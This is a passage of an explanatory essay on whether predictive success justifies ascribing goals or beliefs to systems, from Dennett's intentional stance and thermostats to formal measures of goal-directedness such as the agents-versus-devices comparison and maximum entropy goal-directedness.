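# Does predicting a system's behaviour justify ascribing goals or representations to it?

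## What does it mean to predict a thing by giving it goals?

People often predict what something will do by asking what it wants. A driver slows down because the woman at the kerb seems to want to cross. A trapper baits the trap with food the animal likes, and a chess player facing a computer looks for the move that would help the computer win. Each of them is making a *goal ascription*, which describes a system as pursuing some outcome and usually as believing certain things about how to get there. The *system* may be a person, an animal, a thermostat or a program, and the *observer* is whoever makes the prediction.

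We can often predict what a system will do by assuming it has goals, and philosophers have disagreed for half a century about what that success shows. It may show only that ascribing goals is useful, or it may be evidence that the system has them, as a fever is evidence of an infection. Some philosophers go further and hold that having goals is nothing more than being predictable in this way.

### One thermostat, three predictions

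A household thermostat is a good first case because its workings are well understood. In a common older type, a strip made of two metals bends as the air warms or cools, because the metals expand by different amounts, and the bending opens or closes an electrical contact that controls the furnace. Suppose the thermostat is set to 20 degrees. Someone who knows the properties of the metals and the position of the contact can calculate that the contact will close at 19 degrees, and so predict that the furnace will start. Someone who knows nothing about metals can read the dial, assume that the device works, and predict that the heating will come on once the room falls a little below 20. A child might reach the same prediction by saying that the thermostat wants the room at 20, has noticed that it is colder, and will therefore turn on the heat.

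Philosophers still use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's names for these methods. An observer takes the *physical stance* when predicting a system's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature, the *design stance* when assuming that it works as designed, and the *intentional stance* when assuming that it acts rationally on beliefs and desires. "Intentional" here comes from *intentionality*, the philosophers' term for the way mental states are about things, as a belief may be about the weather. It has little to do with doing something on purpose. Dennett calls a system an *intentional system* if an observer can make many reliable predictions about its behaviour by taking the intentional stance.

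Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, introduced the stances through a chess-playing computer. Predicting its moves by tracing the electricity through it would work in principle but take an absurd amount of labour. (Dennett later asked what an observer capable of such calculations would miss by ignoring goals.) He also judged that the best programs had grown too complex for their own designers to predict from the design. The opponent's only good method was therefore to work out the most rational move, given the aim of checkmate, the rules of the game and the machine's information about the board. Such predictions are precarious because the machine may break down, a weakness in its program may keep it from the best move, or the human opponent may fail to find that move.

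The choice of stance also depends on what the observer is trying to do. Dennett pointed out that the same person can, without contradiction, take the intentional stance while playing against the computer, the design stance while improving its program and the physical stance while repairing it. Breakdowns normally call for the physical stance. Almost anyone can predict from an alarm clock's design when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but predicting what happens when someone pumps it full of liquid helium requires physics. The clock example comes from *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), which also contains his fullest instructions for predicting a system from its beliefs and desires.

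### The recipe for an intentional prediction

The observer first decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out what beliefs, and then what desires, it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. The observer predicts that the system will do what a rational agent ought to do to further those desires in light of those beliefs.

Dennett gives the example of a mouse that can see a cat at a mousehole on its left and cheese at another on its right. The observer supposes that the mouse is rational, that it believes the cat is on the left and the cheese on the right, and that it wants to eat and stay alive. The observer infers from this that the mouse ought to go right, and predicts that it will. Dennett remarks that nobody needs to have studied mice in mazes to make this prediction.

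Dennett gives rules that make "ought" more specific. For beliefs, the observer should credit the system with every truth that its experience has made available and that matters to its interests. A person sitting in a crowded room will normally know that it is crowded, but she will probably not know the ratio of people wearing spectacles to people wearing trousers, although she could easily find out. A false belief needs a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, she may be wrong about the time of the train because a friend told her the wrong time, but she is right about what he said and that he meant no harm. For desires, the observer starts with basic ones, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and adds whatever the system believes to be a good means to them. The observer also starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, and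 lowers that estimate when its behaviour requires it.

These rules depend on each other. An observer can't say which truths matter to a system without some idea of what it wants, and what it wants as a means depends on what it believes. Dennett accepted this circularity and named three constraints on it: the system's needs for survival, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well. The observer still has a lot of room for interpretation. If the mouse goes left, the observer may decide that it had not seen the cat, or that it was less hungry than it looked. People do make such adjustments before they give up the assumption that the system is rational.

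The recipe ascribes very little to a thermostat. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist McCarthy (1979) considered one that turns the heat on at one degree below the setting and off at one degree above, and otherwise changes nothing. The simplest ascription gives it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. This ascription includes no belief about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and it doesn't require the thermostat to grasp the concept "too cold". The sentence "the room is too cold" has parts and a grammar, but McCarthy assigns these to the observer's language, not to anything in the device.

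### Goals, beliefs and representations

A goal, in a sense all sides can accept, is an outcome that a system acts to bring about. This definition is deliberately minimal because the sides disagree about whether acting to bring something about requires more than the right pattern of behaviour. Belief has a similarly broad definition. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines it as the attitude people have when they regard something as true, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that believing something does not require thinking about it at the time. For example, most people believe that they have heads but rarely think about it.

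A *representation* is a state inside a system that stands for something and can be accurate or inaccurate about it. A map is a familiar example of something that represents, although it is outside the head. If a map shows a bridge that has since collapsed, the map is wrong.

A state must be able to misrepresent in order to represent, and an argument by the philosopher Fred Dretske shows why. According to Feser (2010), Dretske began with natural signs, such as spots on the face, which are a sign of measles, and expanding metal, which is a sign of rising temperature. A natural sign always stands for whatever causes it, so it cannot misrepresent anything. When a faulty doorbell rings with nobody at the door, the ringing is a natural sign of the fault. If representing were no more than this, calling a state a representation would only mean that something had caused it. Dretske therefore proposed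 that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and misrepresents when it fails to perform that function. A designer can give a state such a function, and Dretske thought that one could also arise naturally in living things.

The thermostat can be wrong in this way too. McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, imagines telling a child that a candle held under the thermostat will "fool" it into thinking that the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. As a natural sign, the bent strip makes no mistake, because the air around it really is hot, but it fails at its job of indicating the temperature of the room. An observer who assumed that the thermostat had only true beliefs about the room would wrongly expect the furnace to keep running.

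But the child can predict the effect of the candle without knowing there is a metal strip inside. Ascribing a belief means describing the system as a whole, whereas a claim about a representation concerns some part or state within it. An observer can be right about how a system will behave while knowing nothing about its parts. Consciousness is a separate question, because a system might have beliefs and goals without having any experiences. Dennett explicitly left consciousness out when he described the chess computer as an intentional system.

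### What success might license

Suppose an observer ascribes goals to a system and the resulting predictions come true. This success could be taken to justify three different things. The *practical licence* is to keep talking as if the system had goals, which requires only that such talk works. The *evidential licence* is to treat the successful predictions as evidence that the system has goals, where having goals is something more than being predictable in this way. The *constitutive licence* is to say that the system has goals because having goals is just being predictable in the right way.

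Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, accepts the practical use of mental terms for artifacts but holds that "nothing is proved by such attributions." He does not object to people saying that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature or that a door knows when to open. He suggests that they talk this way because tools are extensions of human purposes, so it comes naturally to describe the tools as if the purposes were their own.

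Searle's best-known thought experiment extends the point to more impressive behaviour. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols, until his written answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. Searle thinks it obvious that the man doesn't understand Chinese. An observer could predict the answers by ascribing understanding to him but would, on Searle's view, be mistaken. Searle therefore gives such behaviour little weight as evidence of understanding, and he denies that understanding could consist in it. He argues that the difference between things with minds and things without must be intrinsic to them, because otherwise anyone could choose to count hurricanes as having minds and people as lacking them.

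Whether or not the Chinese room argument succeeds, Searle is right that the stronger licences need additional premises. Successful predictions are evidence of goals only if they are more likely when the system has goals than when it has none. This is doubtful for the thermostat, because its metal strip and a competent manufacturer already explain why the predictions come true. The constitutive licence needs an argument that a predictable system has everything that having goals requires, and making more successful predictions does not provide one.

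Much of the dispute comes from treating different justifications for ascribing goals or beliefs as if they were the same. McCarthy distinguished ascriptions that are useful, because they help us understand, predict or repair a machine, from ascriptions that are legitimate, because they express the same information about a machine as they would about a person. His own heating system is an example of usefulness. When it grew too hot upstairs, the question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. Neither thermostat was mistaken; a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water, but a stuck valve had prevented it. Distinguishing a false belief from a failed attempt is a sensible way to sort the possible faults, and a plumber could do it without holding any view about whether thermostats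 have minds.

McCarthy went further and called it legitimate to ascribe beliefs to thermostats, partly, as he admitted, to provoke. Searle took the claim literally. He asked what it would take for a hunk of metal on the wall to have real beliefs, the kind that can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, and answered that the thermostat was not even a candidate. McCarthy replied that Searle had misunderstood him, and defended himself mainly by appealing to usefulness. He had meant only systems that someone can best describe by ascribing beliefs to them, and his example was the child with the candle. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks such talk is idle, but it leaves Searle's question about what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers largely unanswered.

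Dennett's claims grew stronger over the same decade. In the 1971 paper, he said it was misplaced to doubt whether the chess computer really has beliefs, because his definition required only that people can predict the computer by ascribing beliefs to it. Ten years later, he maintained that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense. The earlier paper gives no reason to accept this later claim.

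Most philosophical positions in this debate are versions of three views. One is instrumentalism, which treats ascriptions of goals and beliefs as useful tools rather than truths about the system. Lancaster University's course notes *The Intentional Stance* interpret Dennett this way. On their reading, Dennett's question is whether treating a system as though it had beliefs or purposes makes it possible to predict what it will do, not whether it "really" has them.

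Inner-state realists hold that beliefs and goals are particular internal states that cause behaviour. Dennett says that, on this view, asking whether a person has a certain belief or goal is like asking whether they have a certain virus. The answer is a fact about the inside of the body, though an outsider can often guess it from the symptoms.

Interpretationists hold that the best interpretation of a system settles what it believes and wants, and that no hidden inner fact could make that interpretation wrong. Dennett compares the question, in its crudest form, to whether someone has style or talent, but he thinks an interpretationist can still treat belief as perfectly objective.

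## Why might predictive success be enough?

The best-known argument that predictive success is enough comes from Dennett's *True Believers*, which holds that to have beliefs is just to behave in ways that can be reliably predicted by ascribing beliefs. Dennett wrote mainly about belief, but his method predicts behaviour from beliefs and desires together, so the argument applies to goals as well.

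Dennett regarded belief as objective, but he held that an observer can detect it only by taking the intentional stance and confirm it only by checking how well that stance predicts what the person does.

### The argument of "True Believers"

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The intentional stance works on people almost all the time.
2. Observers have no other practical way to make the same predictions.
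3. No principled line separates systems that really have beliefs and desires from systems that people merely find it handy to treat as if they had them.
4. Therefore, having beliefs and desires is just being a system whose behaviour an observer can predict reliably, and in quantity, from the intentional stance.

Nobody can predict exactly which shares a trader will buy or the exact words of a politician's speech, so the claim that the stance nearly always works on people may seem too generous. Dennett answers that slightly less specific predictions are often very safe, such as that this trader won't buy utilities today or that this politician will side with the unions against his party. A chess player usually has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering, and an observer who assumes that the player wants to win can ignore the rest.

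Many successful predictions are also too dull for anyone to notice. Dennett imagines the US secretary of state announcing that he is a paid agent of the KGB. Nothing like it has ever happened, yet anyone could predict that the president would confer with the cabinet and suspend him during an investigation, that reporters would write stories about the news conference, and that readers would send letters about the editorials. Dennett thought that no practical extension of physics or biology could predict this chain of events. (He dealt separately with imaginary Martians who could calculate the movement of every particle.)

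Dennett denied that there is a principled line between real believers and other systems because the intentional stance works, at least a little, on a wide mix of things, including mammals, birds and fish. It even works on clams, which keep their shells closed until they are "convinced" that the danger has passed. Where spring storms come late, a gardener should plant apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has arrived. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking a worse one, and used this idea to protect Dennett's water pump. Dennett admitted that some of these ascriptions are metaphors or even frauds, but he thought that any attempt to sort the real believers from the rest would either go on forever or end with an arbitrary decision. He excluded a lectern that "wants" to stay where it is, because ascribing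 this desire adds no predictive power.

These premises don't entail the conclusion. There could be a real difference between believers and other things even if nobody can draw the line, just as night differs from day even though nobody can say exactly when dusk becomes night. The argument is stronger as a challenge to say what else believing could involve. Suppose a woman goes to the fridge whenever she wants milk, offers milk to her guests, doesn't buy more, and is surprised to find the carton empty. An inner-state realist has to allow that a brain scan could show that she never believed there was milk in the fridge. Most people would be more likely to doubt the scan than to accept that.

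On this view, a system can have beliefs even if nobody is observing it. Observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact, just as whether a key fits a lock doesn't depend on anyone trying it. When people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, even the best interpretation may be unclear. Dennett held that in such unclear cases there is no fact about exactly what the person believes.

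### From the thermostat to the person

Dennett answers the suspicion that people differ in kind from thermostats by describing a series of devices between them. He starts by granting a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But even this grants too much, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same control mechanism, connected to other sensors and switches, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. An observer can ascribe to it only the beliefs that something is too far one way or the other and that a certain action will correct it.

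He then adds to the device. He gives it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses the boiler fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes the inner workings more complicated and lets the device arrive at each belief-like state in more ways and use it in more decisions. Each addition also makes the device harder to use for any other job, and the final version would not be expected to work if someone attached it to a train.

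As the device gains more links to the world, fewer interpretations of it fit. Eventually only one is left in practice, though others always remain possible in principle, and Dennett is then willing to say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this particular room. He borrows McCarthy's analogy of breaking a code. A short coded message may have several unrelated solutions, but a longer one is less likely to have more than one.

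In his 1979 paper, McCarthy argued that ascribing beliefs to a machine is most straightforward when we already know its structure, as with a thermostat, but most useful when we know very little about that structure. This supports Dennett's point about practical alternatives, because an observer who cannot see the mechanism has few other ways to predict what the machine will do.

According to Dennett, even a person's beliefs could in principle fit another world. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that what people there call water has a different chemical composition. Someone who changed places with their twin would never notice, just as a thermostat would work the same way if it were moved from a room to a tank. But Twin Earth has to match Earth in almost every detail for the person not to notice, while the room and the tank need very little in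 common for the thermostat to work in both. Dennett concludes that there is "no magic moment" in the progression from thermostat to person, although the difference in degree is so great that we learn very little about how a person works by understanding how a thermostat does.

This account explains why calling a thermostat a believer sounds silly, without assuming that people have some special ingredient that thermostats lack. But it doesn't specify how far along the series a device must be to count as a believer.

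### Davidson and Lewis

Other philosophers reached interpretationism from questions about language. Donald Davidson, in *Radical Interpretation* (1973), asked how someone could come to understand a speaker of a completely unfamiliar language. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, interpreters need to know what the speaker believes to work out what her words mean, and vice versa. Suppose she points at a whale and uses a word that she also uses for salmon. If the word means "fish", she is wrong about whales, but if it means "sea creature", she is right.

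Davidson's solution was to hold belief steady while studying meaning. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about her surroundings, and looks for meanings of her words that fit this assumption, which philosophers call the *principle of charity*. Davidson thought charity was essential to interpretation, so if no interpreter could find a creature largely consistent and right, nobody would have grounds for saying that it had beliefs.

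Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, posed a similar problem about a man called Karl. (Stalnaker, in *Lewis on intentionality*, says the paper began as a response to Davidson.) The interpreter knows every physical fact about Karl, including his history and what would have happened if things had been different, and must work out from this what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis proposed that the beliefs and desires should give Karl good reasons for what he does, and should be roughly those we would have had in his place. The interpreter can then use these attitudes to work out Karl's language. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, admitted that he had put the problem too individualistically, as if Karl were the only one of his kind.

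Lewis and Davidson rely on prediction less heavily than Dennett does. Lewis's interpreter already has all the information needed to calculate Karl's movements, so the point of ascribing beliefs to Karl must be to make sense of what he does. Davidson's interpreter tests a theory against what speakers say, but the aim is to understand them. The evidence consists of sentences they hold true, so the method is of little use to someone observing a mouse. For Dennett, the best interpretation is the most predictive one. All three agree, though, that an interpretation can be correct without corresponding to a list of beliefs written in the head.

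### Do people reason too badly for this to work?

Dennett's method starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, but people are not. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011, first published in 1981) argues that this defeats his account if beliefs and desires are whatever a perfectly rational system would have.

Stich gives the example of an astronaut who sets the controls wrongly and sends his spacecraft into a spin. Perhaps he made a mistake calculating the setting by hand because the computer was down, or forgot to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window. These ordinary explanations make no sense for a system that always draws the right conclusions from its beliefs. Desires raise the same problem. A man who knows that one taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives may still want the chocolate bar at the checkout, although he ought not to. Stich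 adds that psychologists who study errors in reasoning would have nothing coherent to study.

Stich finds two replies in Dennett's work. One, the "hard line", is that when a prediction fails, observers first suspect that the person lacked some information or had an unusual aim, and stop ascribing beliefs and desires to the person if the failures continue. Stich thinks this is wrong about what people do. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich assumes that the boy is not yet good at sums, not that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him.

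The "soft line" is to start with the ideal and then describe less perfect systems, with particular limits on memory and reasoning, until one of them predicts the person well. Dennett was reluctant to accept this at first, saying that building a permitted amount of error into a theory of belief would be like adding a rule to chess that allowed a certain number of illegal moves. He later granted that people learn from experience how others tend to think and use this to correct their ascriptions, but he insisted that the assumption of rationality still underlies them. Henderson (1987), in *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, similarly defends charity as something a translator needs for a first draft.

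Stich prefers the soft line but doubts that the ideal of rationality contributes anything to it. He thinks we judge other people by comparing them with ourselves. He imagines an engineer, Oscar, whose data logically imply that a factory is about to explode, although the theorem needed to show this isn't proved until six months later. Nobody would say that Oscar must have believed what his data implied. Otto, another employee, has memorised the instruction to evacuate when the red light flashes. He sees it flash, but later claims that evacuating never occurred to him. We would suspect Otto of lying or of having a hidden motive. Both men fall short of perfect rationality, but Oscar's mistake is the only one we can imagine making ourselves.

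Stich's examples show that believers need not be ideally rational, but Dennett's criterion can allow for this. An observer who knows that the boy is bad at sums will predict him better than one who doesn't, so the most predictive interpretation will include his weakness. The criterion still needs an account of how irrational a believer can be, and Dennett said little about this beyond insisting that a system with no ability to draw conclusions would not be a believer. If Stich is right about how we make these judgments, how much irrationality is acceptable may also depend on who is judging.

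### Should thermostats count at all?

Jonathan Bennett largely agrees with Dennett but thinks Dennett's standard for ascribing goals is too permissive. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) asks why anyone should explain an animal's behaviour by its goals when chemistry offers deeper and more precise explanations. He thinks Dennett sometimes answers that we often don't know the chemistry, and sometimes that we need no justification because we can look at the animal however we like. Bennett finds neither answer good enough.

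Bennett's own answer is that ascribing a goal can identify what a set of episodes has in common when no mechanical description can. Suppose that a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. A rule connecting one stimulus with one movement covers everything it does, so there is no reason to say that it wants food. Another animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sights and smells. These episodes have in common only that the animal can do something to get food and makes movements that tend to get it. Bennett holds that this justifies saying that the animal wants food and believes that its actions will provide it. His *unity condition* requires goal ascriptions to unify episodes in this way.

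The condition has to allow for mistakes, since an animal may snap at a piece of bark that looks like a fly. Bennett therefore compares each situation with others that the animal would find similar and in which it really could get food. An action counts as food-seeking if it would probably have got the animal food in those situations.

The same test can help us decide which goal to ascribe. When a monkey gives an alarm call, it may want its companions to climb a tree, or it may want them to believe that a leopard is near. The second interpretation gains support if the companions respond to the monkey's calls in different ways on different occasions, but always in ways that are appropriate when a leopard is near.

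A household thermostat fails the test because one kind of input always produces one kind of output. Dennett's improved thermostat would do much better, because no single stimulus or movement is common to all its responses to cold. It could detect that the room was cold from shivering people, a complaint or the calendar, and respond by turning on the boiler, ordering fuel or checking the weather stripping.

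Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, replied that the condition doesn't draw the line Bennett wants. One theorist may see behaviour as unified by a goal where another sees a long list of simple reflexes. He also pointed out that engineers range from dull and habit-bound to brilliantly inventive, and asked how flexible a system must be to have real goals. In his view every system, human or not, only approximates the ideal, just as no real bearing is free of friction. He added that his own rules, to assume rationality and to ascribe no more than the facts require, already cover what is right in Bennett's proposal.

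Bennett can accept much of this reply, because he also treats the justification for ascribing goals as a matter of degree and thinks thermostats are too low on the scale to qualify. The reflex objection is harder to answer from past behaviour alone, since an observer can always describe past episodes as a list of reactions. New situations are a better test. An observer who thinks a fox wants a rabbit expects the fox to try another way of getting it if the usual path is blocked. A list of the fox's earlier reactions gives no reason to expect this. Seen this way, Bennett's condition improves the predictive criterion by specifying which predictions should count.

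### If it isn't true, why does it work?

Inner-state realists hold that beliefs and desires cause behaviour, so they can easily explain why people are so predictable. They ask why ascriptions of beliefs and desires would predict behaviour so well if they described no such causes.

A theory can predict well without being true. For centuries, astronomers used Ptolemy's model to predict the positions of the planets, although the planets do not circle the Earth. But the model's success still had an explanation, and Dennett agreed that the success of the intentional stance needs one too. He remarked that if astrology worked on some people, we would want to know why, and might find that the astrologers had no idea.

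Dennett argues that we can predict people's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to them because evolution has designed them to be rational, to believe and want what they ought to. He called this explanation true but "strikingly uninformative", because it leaves out how the brain achieves this. He thought in 1981 that nobody yet knew.

Stich objects that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which may be false. An animal with plenty of other food might do well to avoid everything that resembles a food that once made it ill. Most of its beliefs about which foods are poisonous would then be false, but the mistakes would do it little harm. Selection can also favour methods of reasoning that are logically invalid but usually give the right answer. Defining "rational" as whatever selection favours would not help, because an observer would then have to study an animal's body, history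 and surroundings before predicting anything, and would lose the main advantage of the intentional stance.

These are good objections to the claim that evolution makes animals rational. They are weaker objections to the more modest claim that evolution makes animals predictable, because an observer who has seen the cautious animal avoid a few foods can predict what else it will avoid. Dennett also became more cautious. In *True Believers* he wrote that our evolutionary history "guarantees" that the stance is a safe bet when we use it on people. By 1993, he agreed with the biologist Richard Lewontin that no principle ensures that selection produces the best design, and wrote that there are "no guarantees".

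John Michael (2015), in *The intentional stance and cultural learning*, proposes that people are predictable partly because they grew up interpreting others who were predictable. Young children, on his view, learn from adults by taking the intentional stance towards them, and become more like them as a result. This makes the children easier for other people to understand from the same stance. For example, a child who realises that adults wait in line because they want to be served in turn may start to wait in line too, and strangers can then predict what the child will do in a shop.

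Michael's account explains some of the predictive success without assuming that what people say about beliefs accurately describes what happens in the brain. But realists can use it too. If interpreting others shapes a child's developing mind, then words such as "belief" are causally connected to the processes that produce behaviour. Some philosophers think such a connection can be enough for a word to refer to something, even when people describe that thing wrongly. For example, people could talk about stars long before they knew what stars were. "Belief" might likewise refer to real brain processes that are very different from what people imagine.

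The proposal is easier to apply to people than to other animals. Trappers can predict a fox even though it did not learn its behaviour by interpreting them, so evolution must still explain part of its predictability. If Michael is right, children should become easier to predict as they get better at interpreting adults, which psychologists could test. Neither evolution nor upbringing explains what kind of mechanism produces the predictable behaviour. Dennett suspected that the brain might contain something like a language, with internal states that roughly match our beliefs, but he denied that the success of the intentional stance was enough to prove it.

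## How can one tell whether a goal ascription has predicted anything?

Dennett's criterion is useful only if observers can tell real predictive success from empty success. Dennett excluded the lectern in his lecture room because it offers only empty success. Suppose the lectern is fully rational, believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. An observer can infer that it ought to stay put, and it does. If that counts as predictive success, everything is an intentional system.

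But everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and Dennett had tailored its belief and desire to fit that fact, "in a quite unprincipled way". If two porters had carried the lectern out of the room, he could as easily have said that it wanted to leave.

An observer should therefore credit a goal ascription only with predictions they could not have made without it, so its success is always relative to some rival description. Ascribing beliefs and desires to a lectern can predict that it will stay put, but the rival description, that furniture stays where people put it, gives the same prediction without them.

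Being right most of the time is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of success. Suppose a chess player has thirty legal moves, six of them worth considering. An observer who knows only the rules has a one in thirty chance of guessing the next move. An observer who assumes that the player wants to win, and will choose one of the six, has a one in six chance. The second observer will still usually be wrong, but the ascription has made a correct guess five times as likely. Dennett learned nothing from ascribing goals to the lectern, even though his predictions about it were always right.

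### Agents against devices

*Agents and Devices*, by the computer scientists Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), turns this comparison into a calculation. It sets out two ways of describing a system using only its behaviour. The first treats the system as a *device*, with a rule that connects inputs to outputs, and is the paper's version of the physical stance. The second treats the system as an *agent*, with a utility function that scores outcomes, and assumes that the agent usually does whatever leads to the best score.

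Some informal examples illustrate their idea. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still leaves its parabolic path to be explained, whereas Newtonian physics predicts that path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A component of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game go, is at the other extreme. It can play well without searching through future moves, so it is entirely reactive. But a mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the goal of winning at go takes a few words to state.

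An observer who doesn't know which rule or goal to use must avoid picking one after the event, which is what Dennett did with the lectern. Orseau and colleagues therefore give every candidate rule a weight in advance, then use those weights to average the probabilities that the rules assign to the observed behaviour. They do the same for the candidate goals. If there are four equally weighted goals, even one that fits perfectly contributes only a quarter of its probability to the average, because the observer didn't know in advance which goal to choose.

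Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, then compares the two averages. Let *A* be the probability of the behaviour averaged over the agents, and *D* its probability averaged over the devices. If the observer starts out thinking that the two kinds of description are equally likely, then:

probability that the system is an agent = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each device rule determined which of four directions the triangle moved in, given its last move and whatever was in the square ahead. There are well over 100 trillion such rules, even before allowing for occasional departures from them. The agents had only four possible goals, one for each balloon, and they too could make mistakes.

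The probability of any exact path is tiny, so the results are easier to read as *negative log likelihoods*. A probability of one in a thousand gives a score of 6.9, and one in a million gives 13.8. A lower score means the description gave the path a higher probability, so the description with the lower score is better.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
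| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reached a balloon by a roundabout route | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Changed balloons on the way (agents may switch goals) | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Changed balloons on the way (agents may not switch) | 64.49 | 92.14 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

An observer turns two scores into odds by raising *e* (about 2.72) to the power of the difference between them. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the difference was 6.85, so the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. When it ran in circles, the odds were nearly 300 million to 1 in favour of a device.

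The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it gave odds of roughly 98,000 to 1 in favour of an agent, higher than the odds for the direct route. Orseau and colleagues explain that this balloon was difficult to reach, which made up for the poor route. Stich had complained that Dennett's method assumes too much rationality, but this inefficient path was strong evidence of a goal because the rival rules predicted it even less well.

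The path on which the triangle headed for one balloon but turned towards another before arriving is more troubling. If the observer considers only agents that keep the same goal, the odds are about a trillion to one in favour of a device. But people often change their minds, so Orseau and colleagues also tried agents that occasionally switch goals. With these, the odds were about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent. Two observers who considered different kinds of agent could therefore watch the same path, calculate perfectly and reach opposite conclusions, each with near certainty.

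An observer who had considered all three descriptions would have had good reason to prefer agents that switch goals, which predicted the path much better than either rival. But there might be a fourth description that nobody has considered. The devices in this experiment could respond only to the square ahead and their last move, while the agents' choices depended on the layout of the whole grid. A device with a longer memory or a wider view might have done better.

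The result also depends on which goals are considered. Someone watching the triangle follow the walls might say that it wanted to avoid them. Orseau and colleagues think this impression fades once the observer notices a simple rule, to turn right when there is a wall in front. They may be right, but avoiding walls was not one of their four goals. The calculation compared the rule with the desire for a balloon, so it was bound to favour the rule.

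Another weakness is that the comparison can favour one description even when an observer would predict better by ignoring both. On the random path, someone who gave each direction a one in four chance at every step would score 138.6 over 100 steps, which is better than either description in the table. The calculation still gives a probability of 92% that the triangle is a device.

### Better than guessing

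In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it is pursuing a particular goal than by treating all its options as equally likely. They call the result *maximum entropy goal-directedness* and present it as a way to make Dennett's idea measurable.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right. The observer knows where the cheese is and has to predict which way the mouse will go. The candidate goal is a utility function that gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for not getting it.

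The next step is to work out what behaviour this goal predicts. If it predicted perfect cheese-seeking, a single wrong turn would rule it out. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by allowing for every possible level of success. For each level, they choose the most random policy that achieves it, where a *policy* specifies how likely the system is to do each thing in each situation. Entropy is a measure of randomness, which explains the name. This method assumes nothing about the mouse except how successful it is at getting cheese. They then use whichever of these policies best predicts what the mouse does.

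Suppose that the mouse turns towards the cheese 90% of the time. The best policy for predicting it also turns towards the cheese 90% of the time. The average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the mouse's choices is:

0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325

An observer who guesses gives each direction a probability of one half, and ln 0.5 is −0.693. The mouse's score is the difference, about 0.37 in units called *nats*. A mouse that always turns towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that turns at random scores 0. The score falls quickly as mistakes become more common, and a mouse that turns towards the cheese 80% of the time scores only 0.19.

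The maximum score for a single decision is the natural logarithm of the number of options. It is 0.69 for a mouse choosing between two options and 3.4 for a chess player with thirty legal moves, so a score of 0.69 would be unimpressive for the chess player. A system with more options or more decisions has more opportunity to show that its success is not an accident, so MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one.

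The lectern rightly scores 0 (ln 1) on this measure if staying put is its only option, because an observer who guesses will always be right. But if the observer lists two options, staying and walking out, the lectern scores 0.69 for the goal of remaining in the room, because it stays every time. It then appears as goal-directed as the perfect mouse. Nothing in the formula rules out the second option, so the observer has to know already that lecterns can't walk.

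Observers also have to choose which outcomes to consider. If a system's own actions count as outcomes, any deterministic system gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. This is a mathematical form of Dennett's complaint about tailoring. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by stating goals in terms of effects on the world, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. They remark that we would learn little by measuring how goal-directed a *language model* (a program trained to produce text) is towards the text it produces.

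Oddly, the measure also gives a score of 0.69 for the goal of getting the cheese to a mouse that always runs away from it, because that behaviour is as far from random as always running towards it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds this misleading could make the score negative when the system does worse than chance. They also warn that a low score doesn't prove that a system has no goal, since it may be pursuing one that nobody thought to measure.

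### The missing cheese and the second mouse

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise several objections to this measure, most of them by changing the story about the mouse.

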